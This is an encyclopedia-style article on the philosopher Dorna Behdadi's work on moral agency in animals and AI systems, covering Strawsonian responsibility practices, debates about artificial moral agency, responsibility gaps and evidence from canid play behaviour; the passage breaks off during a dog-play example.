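# Dorna Behdadi: academic career and work on moral agency in animals and artificial intelligence

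## Who is Dorna Behdadi, and how did they come to study moral agency?

Dorna Behdadi is a philosopher in Sweden who works on moral agency, the standing of a being that can do right or wrong and can answer for it. Most philosophers reserve that standing for humans past early childhood. Behdadi, who uses the pronoun "they", asks whether dogs, toddlers and artificial intelligence (AI) systems might have some of it too. They earned a doctorate in practical philosophy at the University of Gothenburg and now hold a postdoctoral fellowship at Umeå University. The university's undated staff page, *Dorna Behdadi*, viewed on 28 July 2026, lists the fellowship under both the Department of Historical, Philosophical and Religious Studies and the Centre for Transdisciplinary AI (TAIGA).

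On that page Behdadi names sympathy, mentalization (working out what others think and feel) and responsiveness to norms as the parts of moral agency that interest them most. They also mention a background in biology, specifically zoology and ethology (the study of animal behaviour). This training shows in their work, which tends to draw on research into how particular species behave toward one another, whereas many philosophers discuss animals in general.

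### Agents, patients and two ways of treating them

A moral agent is a being that can do right or wrong and is typically open to praise or blame for it. A moral patient is a being that matters morally in its own right, so others can wrong it. A healthy adult is both, and a hurricane is neither. A newborn is a patient but, on almost any view, not an agent. A nurse who handles the baby roughly wrongs it, but a baby who scratches the nurse's eye has done nothing wrong. More unusual is an agent that is not a patient. The usual candidate is a machine without feelings, which could act wrongly although nobody could wrong it. Philosophers call any machine or program that counts as a moral agent, if any does, an artificial moral agent.

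Philosophers who defend animals have mostly defended them as moral patients. Tom Regan, who argued in 1983 that animals have rights, made the same distinction between moral agents and moral patients. He classed animals as patients, meaning that people have duties to them but they have none in return. Behdadi asks whether animals do in fact lack such duties.

Much of Behdadi's vocabulary goes back to the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson and his 1962 lecture on free will, "Freedom and Resentment". Strawson considered whether it makes sense to hold people responsible if earlier causes fix everything they do. He examined what holding someone responsible consists of in ordinary life, rather than looking for a metaphysical fact that would settle the question. People resent those who show them ill will or contempt, feel grateful to those who show them good will, and feel guilty over their own ill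 will toward others. Strawson called these responses reactive attitudes. They depend more on the attitude behind an act than on the damage it does. A stranger who treads on someone's hand by accident can cause as much pain as one who does it out of contempt, but only the contempt gives the victim something to resent.

Resentment can lapse in two ways. The stranger has an excuse if another person pushed them or they did not see the hand. An excuse removes blame for that one act and leaves the stranger as answerable as before for everything else. But if the person who stepped on the hand is two years old, or is in the middle of a severe psychosis, blame seems out of place for this act and for others like it. Later philosophers call this an exemption, which means that the being cannot properly be blamed for anything, at least while the condition lasts.

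People normally take a participant stance toward other adults, treating them as parties to moral relationships who can give and take offence. When they exempt someone, they switch to an objective stance and treat that person as something to manage, train or care for. Strawson allowed that the objective stance can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment or gratitude. He also observed that parents of a small child can hold neither stance in a pure form, because the child is on the way to becoming a participant. He gave such in-between cases only a few lines, and much of Behdadi's work could help fill that gap. In the preprint *Moral Patiency Partially Grounds Moral Agency*, Behdadi adopts Strawson's two stances, holding that a being that participates warrants the participant stance and a being without moral agency gets the objective one.

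In the 2021 paper *A Practice-Focused Case for Animal Moral Agency*, Behdadi distinguishes two views of what qualifies a being for the participant stance. On a capacity-focused approach, a being is a moral agent if it has the right internal features, usually conscious reflection and deliberation. On a practice-focused approach, it is a moral agent because it takes part in a moral responsibility practice, a social practice in which members hold one another responsible, respond when held responsible, and excuse or exempt some individuals.

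The choice between these approaches affects what counts as evidence. It is very hard to test whether a dog deliberates about its reasons, but an ethologist can observe whether a dog that bites too hard in play loses its playmates. The 2021 paper relies on research of that kind.

The two approaches are less distinct than their labels suggest, however. A stone can't take part in a practice, so taking part must require some abilities, and a defender of the capacity-focused approach can reply that reflection is one of them. Focusing on practices also doesn't by itself lead philosophers to count more beings as moral agents. Strawson focused on practices and still largely excluded small children and the severely ill. Behdadi therefore also has to show that taking part demands less than philosophers have assumed, or that it comes in more forms than the adult human one, and they mostly argue for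 this in their papers.

### From animal welfare law to theories of consciousness

Behdadi's earliest publications concern farm animals and the law. The publication list in the Swedish version of Umeå University's *Dorna Behdadi* begins in 2012 with a report from the Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences on the values and definitions in the animal welfare legislation of the United Kingdom, Spain and Argentina. The report's title opens with "the compassionate stock-keeper", an ideal of character for people who tend animals.

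Two years later Behdadi co-wrote an article in the *Journal of Agricultural and Environmental Ethics* with four others, including Frida Lundmark as first author. According to the summary on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, the team started from the fact that over the previous half-century many farmers had become subject to private welfare standards as well as government legislation. They examined the intentions and values expressed in 14 laws and standards from Sweden, the United Kingdom, Germany and Spain. Such rules govern how people treat animals. They don't need to cover how animals treat each other or whether an animal can behave badly, so they deal with animals only as moral patients.

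By 2017 Behdadi had moved to the more basic question of how to decide whether a being is a moral patient. Their article in the Swedish journal *Filosofisk Tidskrift* critically examines the philosopher Peter Carruthers's theory of consciousness. It is one of a family of theories that explain consciousness by "higher-order thoughts", meaning thoughts about one's own mental states. In the simplest version, a pain is conscious only if the being in pain is having a thought about that pain. In Carruthers's dispositional version, the pain only has to be available to prompt such a thought.

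This theory has a harsh consequence for animals. To think about a mental state, a creature needs some concept of mental states, which psychologists call theory of mind. Most animals probably lack this, and very young infants may too. If so, it follows that being in pain doesn't feel like anything to them. On the common view that a being matters morally only if it can have felt experiences, most animals would then not be moral patients. Carruthers drew a similar conclusion about animals in the late 1980s.

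Behdadi (2017) contrasts such theories with the ethics of Regan and of Peter Singer, the utilitarian who made animal suffering central to the subject. Regan and Singer both base moral standing on the capacity for experience, so they extend it well beyond typical adult humans. Theories like Carruthers's accept that experience matters, but they require a sophisticated ability before a being can count as having this basic one. Behdadi warns against settling the question by intuition alone or by unfounded assumption, both because this leads to error and because the ethical stakes are so high.

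The later work on agency criticises a similar mistake. Philosophers have taken deliberate reflection, which typical adult humans do well, and made it a requirement for moral agency, which might require less. The 2017 article is about who can suffer and the later papers are about who can be held accountable for what they do, so an argument about one does not carry over to the other. But someone trained in animal behaviour who had worked on the first question could easily grow suspicious about the second.

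As a doctoral student at Gothenburg, Behdadi spoke to a general audience at TEDx Göteborg, an event with the theme "Disrupting Status Quo". *Moral questions about AI and animals*, the University of Gothenburg's short announcement, describes a talk on whether non-humans, including AI and animals, can be morally responsible for their actions. It gives the date as Monday 18 February without a year, which fits 2019. Behdadi was therefore already considering AI and animals together about a year before the first of the thesis papers came out.

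### The thesis

Behdadi's doctoral thesis, *Nonhuman Moral Agency* (2024), collects four papers. Christian Munthe, a philosopher at Gothenburg, was a supervisor of the thesis and co-wrote the first paper, published in 2020. In it, Behdadi and Munthe propose that the debate about machines should shift from the conditions for moral agency to how far to include machines in human practices. The second is the 2021 paper on animals, which uses evidence from play among dogs and their relatives.

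The other two papers were still with journals when the thesis went to print. "The Moral Claimant Account of Moral Agency" is about moral claimants, who direct blame or demands at others, as opposed to moral defendants, who receive them. Behdadi published an article on claimants in *Philosophical Psychology* later in 2024. The fourth paper, "Moral Patiency Grounds Partial Moral Agency", also exists as the preprint with the slightly different title. It argues that there is some reason to ascribe some moral agency to every moral patient.

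Behdadi's papers share a definition of moral agency as "the competence to participate in moral responsibility practices". Behdadi uses it against an argument that they find throughout the literature, in which moral agency requires free will or a capacity for deliberate reflection, and only humans have these. On this argument, only humans are fit for blame, praise, moral criticism, or talk of virtue and vice, and although animals and machines can do harm, nobody can properly hold them responsible for it. Behdadi rejects the first premise instead of challenging the second by looking for an ape or a program that reflects. If moral agency is a matter of taking part, then whether a being is an agent depends partly on its relationships and surroundings, as well as on what goes on inside it.

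Behdadi concludes that the new approach "appears to make" moral agency in animals and AI more plausible than people commonly assume. This is a much weaker claim than saying that any existing AI system is a moral agent. The support is also uneven, since Behdadi can point to observed behaviour in animals, whereas the paper on machines is a proposal about how to conduct the debate.

The thesis has a second theme, which is clearest in the Swedish summary. Animals and AI systems already have a place in human social life and will probably keep it, and counting them as moral agents could radically change social, moral and legal practices. Behdadi therefore proposes treating the attribution of agency to animals or machines as a question of what we ought to do, rather than a purely theoretical question of what is the case. In the English abstract, Behdadi makes the milder recommendation that the consequences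 be carefully evaluated, but explicitly applies it to withholding agency as much as to granting it, so the traditional answer is not treated as a neutral default.

Behdadi's proposal makes better sense if moral agency resembles citizenship more than fever. A country can reasonably ask whom it ought to admit as a citizen, and the answer depends only partly on facts about the applicants. Whether a patient has a fever does not depend on whether it would be good to say so, and if moral agency is like that, the proposal lets usefulness decide a matter of fact. The comparison with citizenship is limited because a government can make a person a citizen by decree, but no decree could give a being the ability to respond to blame. Defining moral agency by competence seems to imply the same limit, since someone still has to find out which beings have the competence, and the 2021 paper is largely an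 attempt to do this for dogs. The thesis therefore has to address both which beings we ought to count as moral agents and which have the competence, and a critic could fairly ask which answer should take priority when they conflict.

Behdadi defended the thesis on 12 January 2024. The printed volume appeared in December 2023, which is why some lists give that year. The University of Gothenburg's notice of the defence, *Dorna Behdadi* (2024), names an examining committee of three: Barbro Fröding of the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, Sven Nyholm of the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, and Susana Monsó of the National Distance Education University in Madrid. Nyholm is known for work on the ethics of robots and Monsó for work on animal minds and morality. Göran Duus-Otterström of Gothenburg was the substitute. The notice also names John Eriksson of Gothenburg and Manuel Vargas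 of the University of California, San Diego, who has written extensively on moral responsibility.

### Moral emotions and AI at Umeå

In autumn 2024 Umeå University advertised a postdoc in the philosophy of AI, with two years of funding from TAIGA and a start date of 1 January 2025 (*Postdoctoral fellow in Philosophy of AI & Socially-Aware Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Behdadi very probably took this post, since by May 2025 they were speaking at Umeå as a TAIGA postdoc. If so, the original term runs until about the end of 2026.

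TAIGA uses its postdocs to connect fields. The 21 January 2026 version of Umeå University's *Postdocs at TAIGA* lists four, including Behdadi, whose areas are "Social AI" and "Understanding AI". The other three work on human–computer interaction, law and education policy. Behdadi asks when, if ever, guilt, resentment or gratitude toward an AI system is appropriate. They also study the ethics of designing AI to seem human, for example through social cues or a humanlike voice.

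The first of these extends Strawson's subject to chatbots, and the three emotions raise different issues. To resent a chatbot for a cruel reply is to treat it as having shown ill will, and to be grateful to it is to credit it with good will, so both depend on whether the chatbot is in some sense an agent. A user who feels guilty about insulting a chatbot feels that they have wronged it, which makes sense only if it is a moral patient. Someone could therefore consistently hold that one of these feelings is fitting and the others are not.

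Behdadi took up the design question in a #frAIday lecture at Umeå on 23 May 2025. According to the abstract in Umeå University's *#frAIday* (2025), developers build humanlike features into AI systems to make them easier to use and accept. These features tap into, or exploit, human social cognition, and can lead users to mistakenly treat a system as though it had emotions, intentions or moral agency. A common remedy is to notify users that they are dealing with an AI. Behdadi doubts this is enough and calls for approaches that engage the psychological mechanisms behind the tendency.

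An old anecdote supports the doubt. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, recalled that his secretary had watched him build the program for months and still asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. She already had the information a notice would have given her. One anecdote cannot show how often notices fail or whether a better notice would work.

The lecture is also slightly in tension with the thesis. A philosopher who bases agency on capacities can say that the user wrongly believes the chatbot has an inner life. Someone who bases agency on social participation will find the mistake harder to explain, because users who argue with a chatbot, thank it and take offence at it already treat it much like a fellow participant. To call this a mistake, Behdadi needs a standard for participation that does not depend only on how users react. The word "competence"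 in the thesis definition suggests one, since a system could draw reactive attitudes from people without being competent to respond to them. The current project still faces the question of how much competence is enough and how anyone would detect it in a system built to seem humanlike.

Behdadi's most recent article, written with Lowie Vanfleteren and David Sundemo, is more applied. By July 2026 the Umeå staff page listed it as a paper in the journal *AI & Society*. *Exploring Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Primary Care*, by Bogdanffy, Mundzic and colleagues, lists Sundemo as a physician who works in general practice research at Gothenburg. PhilPeople gives the article's main title as "Ethical risks of AI-enabled remote patient monitoring for COPD". COPD is chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term illness that makes breathing difficult, and remote monitoring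 lets clinicians follow patients without having them come in. The article examines a monitoring system called MonitAir. Behdadi and their co-authors observe that health services face staff shortages and a growing number of elderly and chronically ill patients, and that advocates promote AI monitoring as a solution. They find a lack of ethical research on adaptive systems in specific cases of routine care.

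## Why did Behdadi and Munthe want to change the question about machines?

By 2020 philosophers had argued for decades about whether a machine could be a moral agent, mostly by asking which conditions it would have to meet. In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (2020), the first paper in Behdadi's thesis, Behdadi and Munthe advised philosophers to stop asking this question. They observed that it began as a theoretical puzzle, but that AI systems had since come into use in transport, health care, finance and the armed forces, where people have to decide how to treat them. Most of the article reviews the existing debate, so the case for a new question depends on whether that debate really was making no progress.

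### The standard view and the functionalist view

Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, set out a leading version of what Behdadi and Munthe call the standard view in 2006. On her account, a being exercises moral agency when it meets four conditions:

1. It causes a physical event with its body.
2. It has an inner state, consisting of beliefs, desires and similar mental states, that gives it a reason to act.
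3. That inner state directly causes the event.
4. The event has some morally important effect.

The second and third conditions exclude machines. Johnson holds that all behaviour has causes, but only actions can be explained by what the agent believed and wanted. In her view, machines have no beliefs or desires, so their behaviour does not count as action.

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders defended a rival, functionalist view in 2004. They require interactivity (the being interacts with its environment), independence (it can change itself and its interactions without immediate outside influence) and adaptability (it can change how it does this in light of what happens). Floridi and Sanders call the second condition "autonomy", but Behdadi and Munthe call it "independence" because philosophers usually mean much more by autonomy than running without direct control.

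Floridi and Sanders argue that any list of conditions depends on how closely one describes the human example. A close description includes beliefs and feelings, while a coarser one keeps only the structure, which other kinds of things might share.

Suppose a hospital program reads patients' records, sets drug doses through a pump and revises its own rules when patients do badly. If it gave a fatal dose, it could count as an agent that did wrong, because it meets all three functionalist conditions. On Johnson's account, the death would matter morally, but the program would have done nothing wrong, because no belief or desire of its own caused the death. The two sides could agree on exactly how the program works and still disagree about whether it did wrong.

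### Behaving like an agent, and having a designer

Linda Johansson accepted in 2010 that moral agency may require mental states, perhaps even conscious ones. But people can only detect such states in each other through behaviour, so Johansson proposed that people should treat a machine as if it had these states when it shows the features they normally take as signs of them. Behdadi and Munthe call this the epistemic argument, because it concerns what people can know.

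The independence argument is usually made against machines being moral agents. Johnson argues that computer systems will always be products of human decisions, however freely they come to behave, and that any purposes they have come from their designers. Frances Grodzinsky and colleagues argued in 2008 that designers remain responsible for a program even if it changes so much that nobody can find their original intentions in it.

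### Consciousness, reasoning and moral competence

Behdadi and Munthe next test the proposed requirements, starting with consciousness in the sense of felt experience. Defenders of this requirement say that a being needs compassion and a felt grasp of values to judge well, and that blame is pointless if the blamed party can't feel shame or remorse. Floridi and Sanders reply that nobody can look directly into another mind, so the requirement is useless in practice and philosophers should drop it. Behdadi and Munthe think this is too hasty, because with Johansson's approach people can keep the requirement and still ascribe agency based on behaviour, as they do now. They also doubt the common assumption that very advanced machines could not be conscious.

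The epistemic argument has weaknesses. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, considers the objections that people may reasonably think they know other humans are conscious, and that a concept can have conditions that are very hard to check. Gudmunsen responds by limiting the argument to non-humans, since people do not know whether those are conscious. Another problem has become more pressing since 2020. A language model trained on human writing can produce fluent apologies whether or not it feels anything, so its apology is much poorer evidence of remorse than a person's.

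In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) supports doubts that moral agency requires consciousness, but does so by pursuing the kind of question that Behdadi and Munthe advised against. Semler takes four capacities that moral agency seems to need (action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding) and argues that none requires felt experience. For instance, someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack a passport because of it, without the belief feeling like anything. Whether or not all four arguments succeed, they make progress on that question, so it is harder to dismiss as unproductive.

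Rationality is an easier requirement for machines to meet. Behdadi and Munthe point out that forming goals, collecting facts, weighing them and acting on the result are all dispositions, meaning tendencies to respond in certain ways to certain inputs. They think programs such as stock-trading systems, clinical decision systems and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, could meet a rationality requirement within the domains they are built for. These were natural examples in 2020, but each system performed a narrow task. The large language models that philosophers now discuss can answer questions and give reasons across many subjects.

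Some philosophers also require moral competence. In 2007, Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson asked only that a machine do what morality would require and justify it by citing an acceptable principle. Duncan Purves and colleagues objected in 2015 that even a machine whose decisions matched the best human ones would not make them for the right reasons, because it could never have consciousness or practical wisdom. Behdadi and Munthe reply that by saying "never", Purves and colleagues assume what they need to prove, at least if practical wisdom is also a disposition. Behdadi and Munthe concede that a version of the objection based on consciousness is harder to dismiss.

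Language models can now readily cite a principle for what they recommend, but few philosophers conclude that this alone makes them moral agents. This suggests that the Andersons' proposal set too low a standard for moral agency.

### The machine and the child

Behdadi and Munthe find that the debate about machines mostly ignores the central dispute in the wider literature on free will, which is whether free will is compatible with every event having a prior cause. Participants assume that humans have free will and ask whether a machine could be the true source of what it does. According to the independence argument, a machine could not, because someone designed it.

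Behdadi and Munthe answer this objection with a comparison that Thomas Powers offered in 2013. Engineers supplied the hospital program's hardware, code and training data, and its later behaviour follows from these and from the patients it encounters. Similarly, a child's parents supplied her DNA, which serves as a blueprint for her development, and they and her teachers gave her lessons, which could be described as instructions from outside. Her later reasons for acting come from these and from her experiences. If such a history means that the program's acts are not its own, it seems to mean the same for the child, even after she grows up. But adult humans are the standard example of moral agents, so being shaped by others can't be enough to rule out agency.

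An obvious reply is that parents do not design their children. They don't choose the genes one by one, and they rarely aim to produce particular acts thirty years later. If they could pick every value their daughter would hold, and did so to make her obey an employer, many people would doubt that her obedience was her own. Gudmunsen argues that designed systems are generally not responsible because they lack autonomy, though some kinds of design may avoid the problem.

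This reply narrows the comparison but does not refute it. If the test is how tightly a maker fixes the result, a program that follows a written dosage table fails, but one that rewrites its rules in ways its makers did not foresee might pass. Behdadi and Munthe's argument requires only that the second program might pass. They also allow that someone might find a kind of moral competence that secures independence and that humans can acquire more easily than machines.

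*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that free will is necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient, because responsibility also requires a capacity for moral thought. A machine that passed a test for free will would therefore not necessarily be open to blame.

### When nobody seems to be responsible

Some defenders of machine agency accept that last point and separate agency from responsibility. The Andersons say that a machine can do the right or wrong thing without being responsible for it. Floridi and Sanders say that a machine can be a source of evil although nobody should blame it. Behdadi and Munthe see a problem with this separation, because it removes the link between wrongdoing and blame by definition, without an argument. A moral agent who does wrong is normally at least a candidate for blame, and the link is very close on theories of desert, which say that wrongdoers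 deserve blame for what they did.

It also leaves what Andreas Matthias, in 2004, called a responsibility gap. If the hospital program learned the fatal rule by itself and its manufacturer could not have predicted this, neither the manufacturer nor the program seems to be to blame. A patient has then died wrongfully, and nobody is held responsible.

One remedy is to spread responsibility among the designers, users and investors. In some versions they must agree to take it on, so the gap stays open if they refuse. A state or regulator could assign it instead, but would need reasons for how it did so. A deeper difficulty is that taking responsibility for someone else's wrong doesn't change what the wrongdoer deserves. If a man takes responsibility for his brother's theft, the brother deserves no less blame. Likewise, if the program is a full moral agent and the wrong is its own, a volunteer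 can't take over its blame.

Another remedy is to censure the machine, reprogram it, or give it an artificial counterpart of guilt so that it learns. This may prevent future deaths, but it does not settle who deserves blame for one that has already happened. A bolder proposal is to hold machines responsible whenever doing so serves a social purpose, whether or not they are agents. Behdadi and Munthe ask whether people should then hold infants responsible too, if that proved useful. They say each of these remedies needs an ethical argument about who should answer for what, which its supporters have not finished. They do not claim that any of the remedies must fail.

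*The Start Button Problem* (2025) reports that no solution to the moral side of the gap has won enough consensus to count as settled. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the gap a "mirage" on the grounds that AI systems based on optimization have no standing to be held to norms at all, so responsibility falls more heavily on designers and operators. But people are not to blame just because the program isn't. A hurricane has no moral standing either, and often nobody is to blame for the deaths it causes. The argument also has to show that the humans had a duty, and the paper supplies one by requiring operators to verify what the system does. That requirement is an ethical claim about how to allocate responsibility, and Behdadi and Munthe expected such arguments to end in claims of this kind.

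### The replacement question

Behdadi and Munthe draw three conclusions from their review. Philosophers often assume that consciousness matters a great deal for moral agency, but the grounds for this look increasingly doubtful. Participants in the debate use many different and often unexplained concepts of moral agency, so they disagree less than they think. And the dispute between the standard and functionalist views gives little guidance to anyone who has to deal with actual machines. They propose asking instead how, and how far, people should include machines in practices that normally assume moral agency. They add that one could discuss this without using the term "moral agent".

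The hospital would ask several questions instead of just whether the program is an agent. Should the committee that reviews errors ask the program for its reasons? Should a doctor who followed its advice have an excuse? Should anyone reprimand the program? The answers might differ, and each would depend partly on what that practice is for.

Behdadi and Munthe only sketch how to answer such questions. They mention Sven Nyholm's proposal that machines and humans can share agency and responsibility when they work together. Nyholm later sat on the committee that examined Behdadi's thesis. They also discuss John Sullins's comparison of robots with dogs bred and trained for particular tasks. For very advanced machines, Behdadi and Munthe prefer a comparison with children, whom adults gradually treat as more responsible as they grow up.

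They also argue that if people should ascribe consciousness and agency in whatever way has good results, it is better to include some things that are not moral agents than to exclude some that are. This argument needs more than the one sentence they give it. Mistakenly treating a being as unable to suffer can lead to terrible cruelty. The harm in mistakenly treating a being as not responsible for its actions is less obvious, though it may lose a say in matters that concern it. Including a machine by mistake can also do harm, because people may blame the program instead of the managers who bought it. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) observes that regarding AI systems as moral agents would be convenient for attributing responsibility, but concludes that public bodies must keep these systems within complete networks of human moral agency. Behdadi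 and Munthe could answer that inclusion comes in degrees, and that sharing responsibility with a machine need not excuse any human. This is a good answer, but it makes their advice to err towards inclusion much weaker.

They also raise a difficulty for their own approach, which they call the demarcation problem. Suppose the hospital includes in its practice of blame only those who can explain moral reasons. This would exclude a simple program, but also some people with intellectual disabilities who apologize when they hurt someone and expect apologies in return. If the hospital instead includes anyone who changes their behaviour after criticism, it would include those people, but it might also have to include the dosing program. Behdadi and Munthe say they don't know how serious the problem is, and they allow that there might be sound ethical grounds for excluding some humans who are now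 included.

Theories based on capacities face the same difficulty, but their defenders can at least say that they are reporting an unwelcome fact about who is an agent. Under the replacement question, whoever excludes people is making a choice and owes them a justification.

### Deciding whom to include

Philosophers have used the article more for its overview of the debate than as a reason to leave it. Outside philosophy, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) lists it among its references. The search for conditions continues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), which sets out necessary conditions for moral responsibility and argues that language models built on the transformer, the standard design, fail them. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) comes closer to Behdadi and Munthe's diagnosis, noting that both sides assume the issue is which properties a system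 has. It instead looks at conversation as a practice in which speakers keep track of what they and others are committed to. It argues that AI systems have no standing in this practice because they produce sentences for people to assess but do no such tracking themselves, so an approach that starts from practices can also exclude machines.

The most direct criticism comes from Semler's Oxford doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025). Semler quotes Behdadi and Munthe's diagnosis of confusion with approval but calls it a mistake to give up on defining moral agency. In Semler's view, philosophers who disagree about the conditions should make the concept more precise. Semler does this by separating beings whose acts can be wrong from beings that can also be responsible for them, which would remove some of the confusion. Semler then argues that existing AI systems are neither kind of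 being, and that delegating moral decisions to them is wrong even when they are accurate, because what should be a moral action becomes mere behaviour.

So an inquiry into capacities can produce practical advice, but only with the ethical premise that certain decisions ought to be actions. Behdadi and Munthe could fairly say that this premise is what the hospital most needs to discuss.

Semler also discusses their proposal alongside views that base moral standing on relationships, and objects that relationships depend on something deeper. People who keep pigs as pets have come to think better of pigs, but they could form those bonds only because pigs were already intelligent and able to learn. Relationships can also mislead, as when a caller warms to a voice on the telephone and then discovers that it is a recording. And dominant groups have long denied moral standing to people they did not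 care to relate to.

This criticism only partly fits the 2020 article. Behdadi and Munthe do not say that relationships turn a machine into an agent, and they explicitly allow every feature from the old debate to count as a reason for or against inclusion. The hospital still has to know whether the program reports its reasons accurately before it can sensibly ask for them, and whether reprimands change anything before it can sensibly issue one. But Behdadi and Munthe can drop the assumption that one list of capacities settles all such cases, since felt remorse, for example, might matter for blame but not for a review of errors.

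Their precautionary argument is harder to defend. They warn against excluding "actual moral agents", which makes sense only if there is a fact about which beings those are. One can be cautious without knowing which theory of agency is true, but one needs some idea of which theories are plausible, because otherwise caution would be a reason to include even thermostats.

In *How to build nice robots*, Stenseke (2025) shows why neither starting point is enough. If philosophers look only at practices, an AI companion might count as a moral agent because its users treat it as one, even if it lacks the relevant capacities. Slave-owning societies refused to recognize enslaved people as moral agents, even though enslaved people plainly had those capacities. Behdadi and Munthe can condemn that refusal because they ask whom people ought to include rather than whom they do include. But the most natural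 reason to condemn it is that enslaved people could do everything morality requires of anyone, which is again a claim about capacities.

Stenseke proposes that capacities and practices help each other develop over human history, in each person's development and in everyday interactions. Parents, for example, ask a small child to say sorry before she fully understands why, and being asked helps her understand. Stenseke thinks interactions between people and machines are not yet stable or regular enough to produce the kind of norms that interactions between people produce.

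## Can a dog be a moral agent?

Stenseke's doubt about machines is harder to raise about dogs. Dogs already have settled ways of playing with one another, and in the 2021 paper in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy* Behdadi argues that these amount to a moral responsibility practice. The argument has three steps:

1. A being that takes part in a moral responsibility practice is a moral agent.
2. Some canids (dogs, wolves and their relatives) take part in such a practice.
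3. So some canids are moral agents.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The first premise is the practice-focused approach, and the second is the claim about canids, which most of the paper defends. Behdadi chose canids partly because ethologists have studied their play closely and partly because they are not primates. The canid and human lineages split almost 100 million years ago, so the case has to rest on what canids do rather than on close kinship with humans.

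### What taking part requires

Behdadi derives the requirements for moral agency from three accounts of how people hold each other responsible. Michael McKenna compares holding someone responsible to a conversation. A person's act expresses good or ill will, others respond to ill will with resentment, and the person can then explain, offer an excuse or apologize. People who can't follow such an exchange are exempt. Manuel Vargas describes a responsibility system in which blame brings penalties, such as disapproval and avoidance, and praise brings benefits, such as company. People learn the norms through these pressures, and many come to care about the norms for their own sake. Maureen Sie compares the practice to traffic. Drivers mostly follow the rules without thinking until there is a collision. Blame and excuses then work like road markings, showing everyone which moves are allowed.

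Behdadi concludes from these three models that a participant must be able to recognize norms and internalize them, react when others break them, and respond intelligibly when others react to its own conduct. Deliberating about principles is not on the list. The models differ slightly in what they require, though. A participant in McKenna's conversation must be able to answer blame, whereas much of Vargas's system could work through avoidance and learning. The evidence that canids answer blame is weaker than the evidence that they avoid offenders.

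### How canids play

A canid that wants to play often performs a play bow, crouching on its forelegs with its rump in the air. Alexandra Horowitz found in 2009 that dogs use visual signals like this almost only when the other dog is facing them. If the other dog is looking elsewhere, they first bark, paw or bump it to get its attention, and they try harder the more distracted it is.

During play, stronger animals often bite less hard than they could, which ethologists call self-handicapping. They also reverse roles, for instance by rolling onto their backs under a weaker partner. Both habits make an animal vulnerable, and Behdadi argues that they make sense only if the animal expects its partner to follow certain rules. When a partner plays too roughly, the victim may stop, cock its head and squint. Canids avoid or chase off partners that keep biting too hard, or that invite play and then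 attack or try to mate. They are milder with puppies. After a fight, the opponents sometimes approach each other peacefully, and bystanders make friendly contact with the victim.

Behdadi matches these behaviours with parts of the human practice. The victim's startled pause resembles a demand for an explanation, avoidance resembles blame, and continued play resembles trust or praise. Leniency toward puppies resembles exemption, but only loosely, since an adult might tolerate a puppy simply because it is too small to do much damage.

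The evidence is uneven. Horowitz measured how dogs respond to attention, but several of the more detailed descriptions, including those of head-cocking and the forgiveness of puppies, come from the ethologist Marc Bekoff and his co-authors, who already interpret play as a form of fairness. The claim that cheats leave fewer offspring rests partly on a game-theory model.

### What does a play bow do?

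Behdadi relies on the idea that a bow can show a partner that a rough move was only play. The idea comes from Bekoff's *Play Signals as Punctuation* (1995), which analysed films and notes of ten adult dogs and of infant dogs, wolves and coyotes, four of each species, aged three to seven weeks. In dogs, 74% of bows came immediately before or after the bowing animal itself bit while rapidly shaking its head, a move that canids also use in fights and in killing prey. The figure was 79% in wolves and 92% in coyotes. Three other common moves, including ordinary bites, together accounted for only about 15% of the dogs' bows. Bekoff inferred that a bow can mean roughly "I still want to play". The high figure for coyotes fits this, because coyote pups fight more and so have more need to reassure each other.

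Behdadi also cites *Investigating the Function of Play Bows in Dog and Wolf Puppies* (Byosiere, Espinosa and colleagues, 2016) for the related point that play signals help canids tell play from aggression, but the study gives this point little support. The team coded 136 bows by dog puppies and 69 by wolf puppies, recording what both partners did just before and after each one. They saw no head-shaking bites just before or after any bow. The dogs' bows typically followed a pause and led to a chase, but the wolves' bows did not reliably restart play. The bowing wolves bit slightly more often before a bow than after it, which Byosiere and colleagues count as a "maybe" for Bekoff's idea.

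In *Investigating the function of play bows in adult pet dogs*, Byosiere, Espinosa and Smuts (2016) analysed 414 bows by 16 dogs and again found no head-shaking bites just before or after them. Both dogs were usually still before the bow and active after it, and the bowing dog had bitten its partner just before only 27 of the bows. One dog made 190 of the bows, so the sample was lopsided.

Age might explain the conflict with Bekoff. His pups were younger than those in the later study, and dogs largely give up head-shaking bites as they grow. But Bekoff reported no difference between infant and adult dogs, so age can't be the whole explanation unless the adults contributed very little data. The paper doesn't give the numbers that would settle this.

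Work since Behdadi's paper has mostly favoured the restart account. For *Don't stop me now, I'm having such a good time!* (2022), Maglieri, Zanoli and colleagues filmed 24 Czechoslovakian wolfdogs, a cross between German shepherds and wolves. They recorded 76 bows in 118 play sessions. A bow typically came about 2.8 seconds after the partner's last move, compared with about 0.7 seconds between ordinary moves, and 74 of the 76 bows got a playful response. They found no sign that bows mainly introduced rough contact. A later review, *Nuancing 'Emotional' Social Play* (2024), also describes the canid bow as mainly a way to restart or prolong play.

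A different signal, the relaxed open mouth, may do the clarifying. In the same wolfdogs, it often preceded a rough move, and Maglieri and colleagues suggest that it means something like "I am not cheating". *Laughter, play faces and mimicry in animals* (2022) also concludes that such expressions probably help animals avoid real fights. This would help Behdadi show that canids communicate about what is acceptable, although a signal given before a rough move is more like a warning than an apology.

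### Jethro and Zeke

Behdadi's main example is an observation by Bekoff and the philosopher Jessica Pierce. Jethro bites Zeke too hard and Zeke stops playing. Jethro bows, and the game can continue. Behdadi interprets this as Zeke asking Jethro to account for the bite, and Jethro replying with the bow that he didn't mean it. Zeke then has to trust that Jethro is being honest.

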